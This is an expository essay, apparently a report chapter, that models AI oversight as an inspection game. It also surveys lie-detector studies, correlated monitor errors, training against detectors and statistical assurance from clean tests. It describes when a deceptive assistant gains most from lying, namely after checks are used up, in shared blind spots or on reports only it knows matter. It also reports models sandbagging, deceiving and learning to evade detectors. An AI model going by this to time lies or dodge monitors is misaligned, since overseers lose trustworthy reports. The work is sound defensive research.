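For n periods and r inspections, with the same payoffs, the game is worth this much to the violator:

C(n − 1, r) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, r)]

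Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Two periods and one inspection give 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, as before. If the company can check three of ten reports, the value is 84/(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) = 84/176, or about 0.48. It falls to 0.20 with five checks and 0.04 with seven. In a long series, if the company checks a fraction f of the reports and f is below one half, the value is close to 1 − 2f. In the opening case the company checks 1,000 of 5,000 reports, so f is 0.2 and the value is about 0.6.

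With three checks for ten reports, the company should check the first report with probability 46/176, or about 26 percent. It keeps this probability slightly below three in ten because the assistant can lie safely once it has seen the last check.

Von Stengel allows several violations with different rewards. In his example, someone steals nuclear material bit by bit, and the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb. Here K is greater than 1 and detection is terminal. The inspector's best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the violator plans or has already got away with. This makes them practical to use, because an inspector usually doesn't know about violations in the periods he left unchecked.

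The best plan depends on the penalty. If being caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should choose which periods to inspect at random, with every possible set equally likely. With three perfect checks on ten reports, an assistant that needs one lie then succeeds with probability 70 percent. That probability falls to 29 percent if it needs three lies and 8 percent if it needs five.

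If instead one lie is enough and the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from a successful lie, the value of the ten-report game falls from 0.48 to 0.04. Penalties this large are common among humans, since a caught fraudster may lose a career or go to prison. It is less clear what an AI system would lose. If the company is going to replace the assistant next month anyway, losing access may be almost no penalty, and the checks can catch lies but do little to deter them.

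The inspector can gain by announcing the random plan and committing to it, for example with a roulette wheel that both sides can verify. In the two-period game, if he commits to checking the first period with a probability slightly above 1/3, the violator prefers to wait, and violates in the second period only if the inspector has already used the check. The total risk drops from 44 percent to about 33 percent. But the violator has to believe the commitment. Once the inspector expects honesty in the first period, he is tempted to save the check for the second, and a violator who expects him to do so is no longer deterred from violating in the first.

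A company can also make it useless for the assistant to count past checks. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), a paper on scheduling methods, includes a plan for a team of inspectors that requires the gaps between inspections to follow an approximately exponential distribution. The chance of an inspection at any moment then doesn't depend on how many came before. The equivalent for reports is to decide at random, separately for each one, whether to check it.

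Such a plan makes the workload uncertain. If the company checks each of ten reports with probability 0.3, the game is worth 0.40 to the assistant instead of 0.48, but the company needs more than three checks 35 percent of the time. This uncertainty matters much less in a long series. With 5,000 reports and a probability of 0.2, the number of checks stays between 915 and 1,085 in more than 99 percent of years, so a company with a little spare capacity can keep its checks unpredictable.

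### When a predictable check is better

Random timing helps because the inspector cannot check everything, but it helps much less when a few reports matter far more than the rest. Suppose that nine reports have stakes of 1 and one has stakes of 10, the company can make only one check, which always catches a lie, and an assistant that is caught loses access but faces no other penalty. If the company picks a report at random, the assistant lies in the important one and gains 10 × 0.9 = 9 on average. If the company always checks the important report, the assistant can gain only 1, by lying in one of the others. The best random plan checks the important report about 90 percent of the time and one of the others the rest of the time. This reduces the average gain to 0.99, only slightly less than when the company always checks the important report.

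So a company should first check every report that could decide a release, if it can identify them and has the capacity to check them all, and then check a random sample of the rest. The assistant will know that every release report gets checked, but this helps it only if it can find a lie that the check is likely to miss.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about an inspector who divides effort between two parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party chosen at random if each extra hour adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and divide the effort in a fixed way if each extra hour adds less.

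For example, suppose the company has ten expert hours for two equally important reports, and spending all ten on one report catches a lie in it 90 percent of the time. If five hours catch a lie only 20 percent of the time, perhaps because repeating the experiment takes longer, the company should pick one report at random and check it fully. It then has a 45 percent chance of catching a lie in either report. But if five hours catch a lie 70 percent of the time, giving five hours to each report is better, even though the assistant knows how much checking each will get.

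Another approach is to even out the stakes. Axelrod notes that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, as in a staged withdrawal of troops, so that neither side has an especially good moment to break it. A company could release a model in small steps and require new evidence at each one. According to Axelrod and Iliev, when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to use a means of deception as soon as possible and for as long as possible. A deceiver would then have no reason to build up a clean record first, so the company could learn more from an honest record. The difficulty is making sure that the steps are small. If the model can do irreversible harm at the first step, the report used to approve that step is still decisive.

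### How much depends on the assumptions?

Real inspections can miss violations, which Dresher's model doesn't allow. In the two-period game, if an inspection catches a violation with probability d, the game is worth 1/(1 + 2d) to the violator as long as d is at least one half. This value is 0.36 for d = 0.9 and 0.5 for d = 0.5. When d is below one half, the violator gains on average even from a violation he knows the inspector will check, so he always violates, and the game is worth 1 − d.

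Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a single decision in which a successful violation gains l, a detected one incurs a fine F, and an inspection detects a violation with probability d. Violation is no better than compliance if the inspector inspects with probability at least l/(d(l + F)). In the opening case, the company catches a given lie with probability 0.18, which deters the assistant only if the penalty for being caught is at least 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, times the gain from the lie. For a lie in a shared blind spot, d is zero, so neither random timing nor a larger penalty helps.

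The inspector's plan depends less on the violator being rational. In the two-period game, checking in the first period with probability 1/3 holds the violator's average payoff to at most 1/3, even if he chooses badly or at random, provided the game's payoffs are right. Commitment, however, works only if the violator understands the plan and responds to it.

The threshold model makes stronger assumptions about the deceiver, which has to judge the stakes, care about later opportunities and keep the same aim throughout. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could not reliably pick good moments for its secret tasks, which is some evidence that current systems meet these requirements imperfectly. But a deceiver can follow a threshold without remembering earlier reports or calculating V. An assistant that lies only when a report looks important enough behaves much as the model predicts. Counting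 the company's remaining checks is harder, because the assistant has to keep track of them from one report to the next.

A deceiver doesn't have to work out a strategy in advance, either. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also model a large population whose members copy whoever is doing better, so violations spread as long as violators do better than those who comply. Training could have a similar effect on an AI system if it rewards lies that reviewers miss and penalises those they catch. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly AI systems respond to the risk of being caught.

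Both sides also need to know which reports matter. In the ten-report example, if only the assistant can tell, the company has to check at random and the assistant's expected gain goes back up to 9. This could easily happen in research, where a small result about a measuring method might later support an entire safety case. Conversely, if the assistant cannot distinguish a real release report from a planted test, it may waste its one lie on the test.

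Axelrod assumes that the stakes don't depend on the deceiver's choices, and he shows that a simple threshold may no longer be best in a broader class of models. For instance, the assistant may learn from a company's release schedule that a more important report is due next week, which gives it a reason not to lie in the current report even if the lie would otherwise be worthwhile. He also warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A company that has learned what to expect from thousands of minor reports could easily make this mistake with the report on its next model.

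## How well are lies by AI systems detected, and does detection reduce lying?

The detection rates in the examples so far were hypothetical. Researchers have begun to measure real ones, which depend heavily on the kind of lie. A detector may catch half of the lies of a kind it was trained on, but fewer than one in ten of another kind.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled answers to test lie detectors. The answers came from eight families of AI models, in 12 settings that tempted the models to lie. In a typical setting, the researchers asked a model a factual question neutrally and took its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance after telling the model to protect a family's public image. If the second answer contradicted the first, another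 model, GPT-5, reviewed the case and the correct answer to judge whether the second answer was a lie. In other settings, models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, hid their abilities or misdescribed their reasoning. One model was told in its instructions that it would be deleted if its chess rating rose above a limit. It then gave the wrong answer to a chess puzzle and kept that answer when the user asked it to reconsider.

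The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to recognise lies by training them further on labelled examples. They used half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truth, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the lie types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model without the extra training. More varied training data did not help.

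The detectors seem to have learned to recognise each setting rather than lying itself. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability also recognised models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies did not recognise lies in role-play. According to Hopkins and colleagues, Liars' Bench, a 2025 test collection, had already shown that detectors do not generalise from one type of lie to another.

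Showing a large model the transcripts and asking whether the assistant had lied worked much better. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models were close to chance.

The highest scores probably overstate how well such a model would do with the company's research assistant. Many of the transcripts show why the model lied, such as an order to protect a client or a threat of deletion. In some settings the instructions told the model to lie, and the researchers call these cases trivial for a monitor that sees everything. An assistant with its own reason to lie would leave no such clue. The score also measures agreement with GPT-5's labels, so it would still be high if both models misread the same cases.

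Those labels are uncertain. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the original labels, partly because the original rule counted any switch to the user's opinion as a lie, even though many switches were probably random. In a small comparison, with at most ten cases of each type, GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's in 60 to 100 percent of cases.

Some of the answers may not have been lies. In one setting, a star next to an answer led a model to choose it, but the model gave a different reason. If the model had no access to the real cause, it was mistaken rather than lying. A model playing a spokesperson may also believe different things in that role.

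### From AUROC to missed lies

AUROC sums up a detector's performance over all possible false-alarm rates, but a company has to choose one. Suppose it accepts a rate of 1 percent, or about 50 false alarms in 5,000 honest reports. To estimate how many lies it then catches, assume that the detector's scores for truths and for lies follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let g be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between the scores of a random lie and a random truth then has an average of g and a standard deviation of √2, so:

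AUROC = Φ(g/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Only 1 percent of truths score more than 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the company flags every report above that level. It catches a lie with probability:

d = Φ(g − 2.33)

For an AUROC of 0.95, g is 2.33. This puts the threshold at the average score of a lie, so the company catches half of the lies. The table gives the share of lies caught at other values.

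| AUROC | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of all lies at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, even though that score looks close to perfect. If the assistant tells a new kind of lie and the AUROC drops to 0.75, the detector misses 91 percent at the same false-alarm rate. When a single undetected lie is enough, the miss rate is also the total risk, even if the company runs the detector on every report.

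Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate depends on the few truths with the highest scores, so it is better to measure the detection rate directly. Direct measurements can also be wrong. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes, which are simple formulas for detecting deception from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (2026) repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold, and got 73.2 percent after correcting it, which raises the miss rate from at most 4 percent to about 27 percent.

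### Why a new kind of lie is a blind spot

When a detector misses a new kind of lie, it is likely to miss other lies of that kind too. For example, a detector might catch nearly all lies about a model's abilities but almost none about experimental results. It would catch about half the lies in an even mixture of the two, but miss almost every lie from an assistant that lies only about experimental results.

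Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026, shows how much a detector's score can change from one collection of lies to another. Nineteen teams built detectors for models from three families and tested them on two collections. The organisers' baseline was a small model that read each conversation and judged whether it contained a lie. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the baseline had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one collection but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the other.

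The contest also shows that detectors can improve on difficult lies. The best entries averaged about 0.95 across both collections by reading and questioning the suspect model, and about 0.97 when they could also use its activations. But teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes and adjust it based on its score, whereas a company that faces an unfamiliar lie gets no such feedback. The organisers kept the final test data secret for this reason, and the results on that data were not yet out when EleutherAI wrote its account.

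Probes can score below chance on a new kind of lie, which means they tend to rate lies as more honest than truths. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five probes on a wide range of deception data. Each worked well on some lies but scored significantly below chance on at least one new collection. With lies like those, a company that reviewed only the reports a probe rated most deceptive would catch fewer than if it picked reports at random.

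Ordinary training may cause the same reversal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment on four models trained with rewards for answers a computer could check. The training did not target the probe, but the probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376. In the paper's own tests, probes trained only on models that followed instructions honestly scored near zero in deceptive contexts, while probes trained on both kinds of context scored 1.000. The activations still contained the information, but the first probes classified it backwards. To correct this, a company would need examples of the kind of deception it hopes to catch.

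More encouragingly, *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a Qwen model also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The probe worked across languages too, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the prompts that asked for lies. But these models lied because a prompt told them to, so the probe may have found a shared sign of lying on request that a model might not show when it lies without being told to.

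Much of the available data comes from models that were instructed to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, trains its detectors on a part of Liars' Bench where the model is given such instructions. An answer there counts as a lie if it is wrong and the model otherwise gets the question right. Instructed lies are easier to label, but a detector trained on them may not recognise a lie that nobody asked for.

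### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A company could add a second monitor from another developer, in the hope that it notices what the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. They had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

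p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the chance that both err on the same case is 0.5 percent when their errors are independent and about 2.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

When the researchers read the models' judgments from their activations, the second model exposed only about 40 percent of the better model's errors. Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' accuracy mattered more than their families. Larger panels may not solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much independent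 information as two.

None of these models was trying to deceive anyone, and they judged fixed claims rather than each other's writing. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. The company gives both monitors a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both monitors accept both statements, they must share an error. But the method can't detect a shared error when both accept the false statement and reject the true one, because it can't distinguish those answers from correct ones. After the researchers removed the models' bias towards answering yes, the method revealed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data.

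Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A company that upgrades all its monitors may therefore miss fewer lies in total, but a larger share of the lies that one monitor misses may also escape all the others.

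A copy of the assistant is a particularly doubtful monitor. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5 percent of the errors in their own output that they would correct in text from elsewhere. The company can reduce the problem by presenting the report as someone else's work. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" In EleutherAI's tests, the same change of viewpoint worked very well for one Qwen model, but not for the Gemma and Nemotron models.

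Similarity to the model being monitored sometimes helps a monitor detect lies. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each one with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The replies contained no clue about which denials were false, but three AI judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer.

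This approach is much less useful for new research. If the assistant reports what an experiment found last night, the monitor has no stored fact to compare it with, so it has to examine the logs, the code and the reasoning. EleutherAI similarly says, from its own work with AI agents, that a misleading report may depend on how the agent weighed the evidence, and that it is unclear how a weaker judge could detect that.

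### Human reviewers and rare lies

The company may ask people to review whatever its detector flags, but people are poor judges of single statements. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which people distinguished lies from truths only slightly better than chance.

Reviewers would also encounter very few lies. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss more of them when targets are rare. Their participants missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did.

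Suppose one of the 5,000 reports is false, and the company uses a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The detector flags the false report with probability 0.83, along with about 50 honest ones. The overall detection rate falls to 77 percent if a reviewer misses 7 percent of the lies in such a pile, and to 58 percent if the reviewer misses 30 percent. Reading research reports differs from searching images, so the real figures could be better or worse. The company can measure them by adding its own false reports to the pile, which also exposes reviewers to lies more often.

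### Does the risk of being caught reduce lying?

The theory of patient deceivers assumes that they respond to the chance of detection. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by varying that chance. Models from six families played a game in which an honest choice earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100 and failed deception lost 100. If the chance of being caught is p, deception earns an average of 100 − 200p points, so honesty earns more when p is above 0.45.

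The researchers set p at 11 values from 0 to 1, and each model played 50 rounds while seeing its ten most recent results. They also used the prompt to give the models different beliefs about the risk. Models prompted to be overconfident deceived almost every time, even when p was close to 1, while those prompted to be pessimistic almost never deceived, even when p was 0. Models with a less definite prompt deceived less as the risk rose, but many still deceived when p was above 0.45.

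This suggests that a company's checks deter a deceiver only if the deceiver believes they work. But the overconfident models may simply have followed their prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that had formed its own belief about the risk would ignore so many failures.

Criticism alone may not deter a model either. In *LH-Deception*, AI models worked through 14 linked tasks for an imaginary start-up while another model supervised them. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money, put the models under pressure. Afterwards, a third model read the whole record and marked deceptive behaviour. Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of deceptive interactions ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

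The supervisor trusted the more deceptive models less, but they often ignored its feedback. In one case, it repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify its sources more precisely, and the model eventually said it had taken in the requirement but kept citing incorrectly. The supervisor could criticise the models but not end their access, and the researchers did not vary the risk of being caught, so the study provides little evidence about how models would respond to a real penalty. Its count of deception also includes evasive answers and omissions, so its rates are higher than rates of lying alone.

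The study shows why a company should not judge each report in isolation. When the auditor had the whole history, it found 7.1 percent more deception than when it saw only the step after each event. Some of the extra cases were omissions or misstatements that came several steps later. A longer record is not enough, however. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, assesses each claim when the agent makes it and then tracks any correction, because a later action can hide an earlier failure and an agent can correct a misleading claim before the task ends.

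### Training against a detector

If the company trains the assistant on its detector's verdicts, the assistant may learn to be honest or to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which happens. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an executive asks an app's AI assistant about recent problems. The truthful answer admits that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive one denies any incident.

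The researchers then trained a small Llama model with simulated reviewers who valued an undetected lie at 2 points, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. When the detector caught 95 percent of the lies in the original data, only 8 percent of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When it caught 57 percent, 93 percent of the answers were deceptive. The change was abrupt. Below a detection rate of about 70 to 75 percent, more than 85 percent of answers were deceptive, and almost all of these deceptive answers escaped the detector used in training.

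The rewards alone do not explain this threshold. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability d, a lie would earn 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, on average. That is more than the 1 point for the truth only if d is below one third. The models learned to deceive at much higher detection rates because they could find the lies that the detector missed. During training, a model tried several answers to each question and learned from the ones that scored best. This is the problem of the weakest check from the earlier calculations, and the model could solve it without planning.

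The amount of deception therefore depended on the training method. When the model learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of its own attempts, fewer than 25 percent of its answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model also kept it honest when the detector caught about 70 percent of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90 percent of its answers were undetected lies. The exact thresholds come from one set of simple lies and small models, so they may not hold for a more capable assistant. Cundy and Gleave expect that larger models could learn to evade a detector from fewer examples, although detectors also tend to work better on larger models.

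A fixed monitor can also look successful at first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, started with three small models that earlier training had made deceptive. Each model played a professional with a hidden motive or a mistake to conceal. When they trained the models with a fixed monitor that penalised deception, the deception rate fell and then rose sharply, because the models replaced the lies that the monitor recognised with more elaborate ones. By the end, between 80 and 87 percent of the models' answers were deceptive. For the largest model, the rate was 31 percent after training without a monitor and 80 percent with one, though results varied widely between runs.

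A company that stopped measuring during the initial fall would draw the wrong conclusion. It would also be misled if it used the same monitor to measure the result, because flagged lies can decrease while actual lies increase.

Li and colleagues had more success when the monitor kept learning during training. A separate model checked the monitor's accusations against the record, so the monitor was not rewarded for false ones. The deception rate in role-play ended between 6 and 9 percent. When a smaller monitor oversaw a larger model, the final rate was about 6 percent. GPT-5.6 measured these rates and agreed with human reviewers on 93.3 percent of 480 samples. It disagreed with them about as often as the models still deceived, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

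Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one extra monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the others. The company would also have to remeasure its detection rate after every round of training, using lies that the newly trained model tells. If training has made such lies rare, the company may need a very large number of reports to find enough.

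## How much clean evidence shows that total risk is small?

A company that cannot check every report might test the assistant before relying on it, by having it write N reports on experiments whose results the company already knows. Suppose the company finds no lies. If the assistant lies in each report independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^N. At p = 3/N this is about e^(−3), or 5 percent. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one lie, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

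Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it. If none of 3,000 patients has a seizure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

A long series in which one lie is enough to cause harm needs much stronger evidence. To hold total risk to 1 percent over 10,000 decisions, the lie rate has to be about one in a million, and showing this takes about three million clean tests. For the same 1 percent limit, a series of any length needs roughly 300 clean tests per decision. If the company also checks every decision in use and independently catches 90 percent of lies, it can tolerate a lie rate ten times higher, which reduces the requirement to 300,000 tests.

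A year of ordinary work without a lie is little evidence that the total risk is small. After 5,000 honest reports, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06 percent on the lie rate. If the rate is at that limit, the chance of at least one lie in the next 5,000 reports is 95 percent.

The company's tests also have to catch lies when they occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before concluding anything from their absence. If a test catches a lie with probability d, a clean record only limits p × d, so the bound on the lie rate p becomes 3/(Nd). A detection rate of 50 percent doubles the number of tests needed. For lies that every test misses, d is zero and no number of tests is enough.

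### Why testing alone runs out

Engineers faced this problem long before deceptive AI was a concern. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

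They preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it. For an observer who starts with no information, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t with this probability:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It would need a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have an even chance of lasting another billion. By the same formula, the company needs 990,000 clean tests for a 99 percent chance that the next 10,000 decisions are all honest. This is about a third of the number required by the rule of three, because the two calculations define assurance differently.

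An observer who starts out confident needs fewer tests, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of their examples, someone who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

Another possible source of that belief is the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, an observer who began with no information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last ten assistants were honest, the chance that the next one is honest would be 11 in 12. Even this estimate assumes that the new assistant resembles the old ones and that the company knows the old ones were honest.

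Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing exposes common faults first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long clean run after each repair before they can trust the repair. The company likewise needs a long clean run after it retrains an assistant that it caught lying, because the assistant may have learned to evade the check.

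Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these kinds of evidence helps but often leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude. They still held this view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), although they denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulated environment and the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. An AI company could probably generate three million test reports, but it would also need a reliable way to recognise the false ones.

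They also recommended more attention to a different claim, that a system has no relevant fault at all. If the company were 99.5 percent sure that the assistant never lies, its total risk would be at most 0.5 percent however many reports the assistant wrote. Clean tests support this claim only weakly, because an assistant that lies once in ten million reports would still have about a 74 percent chance of passing three million tests.

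### Certificates for a chain of milestones

Clean tests can show much more if the deceiver has to succeed several times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what a clean record can certify in such cases. They start from a common test for dangerous abilities, in which evaluators divide a harmful task, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers, into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. The evaluators place the agent at the start of each milestone and let it try a few times. If it fails every time, the record is a "clean sheet".

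These tests measure single attempts, but an agent in real use may make many. Let k be the number of milestones, p the agent's chance of passing a milestone in a single attempt, and B the total number of attempts. The earlier approximations come from counting the possible positions of the agent's successes among the attempts.

Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can start at any of B − k + 1 places, and each possible run succeeds with probability p^k. By the union bound, the total risk is at most (B − k + 1)p^k, or about Bp^k when B is much larger than k.

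If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the k successes it needs can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, so the risk is about (Bp)^k/k! as long as successes are rare. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if every failure erases all progress, but multiplies it by 16 if failures erase nothing. With a single checkpoint after the second milestone, the risk is about B²p⁴/2, so doubling the attempts quadruples it.

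They applied this to a published record from 2024, in which Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten attempts at each milestone. If every milestone has the same success rate p, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)^40. This is 2.5 percent at p = 0.088, so the record rules out a higher shared rate at 97.5 percent confidence. If the rates differ but still fit the record, four successes in a row are no more likely than they would be with equal rates of 0.088.

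At a success rate of 8.8 percent, an agent passes four milestones in a row with probability 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. If failures erase all progress, 169 attempts contain 166 places where a run of four could start, so the total risk is just under 1 percent. This slightly overstates the risk, because failed runs also use up attempts. A more exact computer-assisted proof raises the number of certified attempts to 185.

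If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the same 40 tests certify only ten attempts. The risk is 0.8 percent after ten attempts and 1.2 percent after eleven. An agent with this success rate would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, evaluators need about 1,200 clean tests if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. The first figure is low because success rates of 0.3 percent at each of four milestones multiply to about one in ten billion. Testing the whole chain at once would take tens of billions of clean runs to show the same thing.

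### What the milestone tests do not check

The certificate is valid only if the agent's success rates in real use never exceed those in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption, which fails if the agent improves with practice, finds a route around a milestone, or reaches one in a better position than the evaluators set up. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

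A hidden factor like the one in the earlier counterexample also invalidates the certificate. Suppose that in 8.8 percent of cases some factor, such as a working password left in the system, makes every attempt succeed, and that otherwise every attempt fails. If evaluators set up each test afresh, each attempt succeeds with probability 8.8 percent, and the chance of seeing no successes is exactly the same as in the example. But in real use the agent has an 8.8 percent chance of passing all four milestones in its first four attempts, which is almost 1,500 times the probability used in the certificate.

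For the research assistant, passing a milestone could mean getting a false report past a reviewer. In that case, a shared blind spot would be a hidden factor of this kind.

### Conversations and changed agents

Other researchers bound the risk of each step directly. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, did this for conversations in which a user tries to get a harmful answer from a language model. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least 0.95, whatever happened in earlier turns, its probability of staying safe throughout is guaranteed to be at least 0.90 for only two turns. The guarantee falls to about 0.60 for ten turns and about 0.08 for fifty.

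They improve on this by measuring how far a conversation is from becoming unsafe. If the model has probability at least β in each turn of staying safe and keeping a fixed share of that distance, it has probability at least β^k of staying safe for k turns. This helps when β is higher than the lowest safety rate in any single turn. They also show that without some such structure, the simple product can be exact, so no better guarantee is possible.

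The guarantee covers only small changes to the user's messages, such as five altered characters. It does not cover persuasive attacks that change the meaning, although under one such attack the six models tested stayed safe more often than the bound required. The researchers took 100 samples for each type of conversation state. By the rule of three, 100 clean samples support a safety rate of about 97 percent per turn at best, which gives only a 22 percent chance of staying safe through 50 turns (0.97^50).

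Safety on single requests may not carry over to conversations at all. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can have the same score on a training objective built from single requests even if one is unsafe in every turn of a conversation and the other is never unsafe. They can bound the risk only by assuming that the training examples cover the harmful situations that arise later and that what the model learned from the examples carries over to those situations.

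A company that already uses an agent can also use its logs to assess a planned change, such as a stricter check. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay each recorded episode up to the point where the new check would first have acted differently. If there is no such point, the recorded outcome stands. If the check would have ended the episode, the company counts the harm done before then. If the check would have refused one action and let the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would have done next, so the company has to rerun the episode from a saved state, find similar recorded cases or assume the worst.

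In one experiment, a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such checks. Rerunning only the episodes that each check would have interrupted led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. If the log recorded that harm occurred but not when it occurred, the highest harm rate that the researchers had to allow for was up to 2.5 times as large.

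This method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the new check. When the researchers told the agent about the check, the replay mispredicted its behaviour. A deceiver that learns about a stricter check has even more reason to change what it does.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

A test that ends safely can still show how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the probability of a dangerous answer to each request, even if no such answer appeared.

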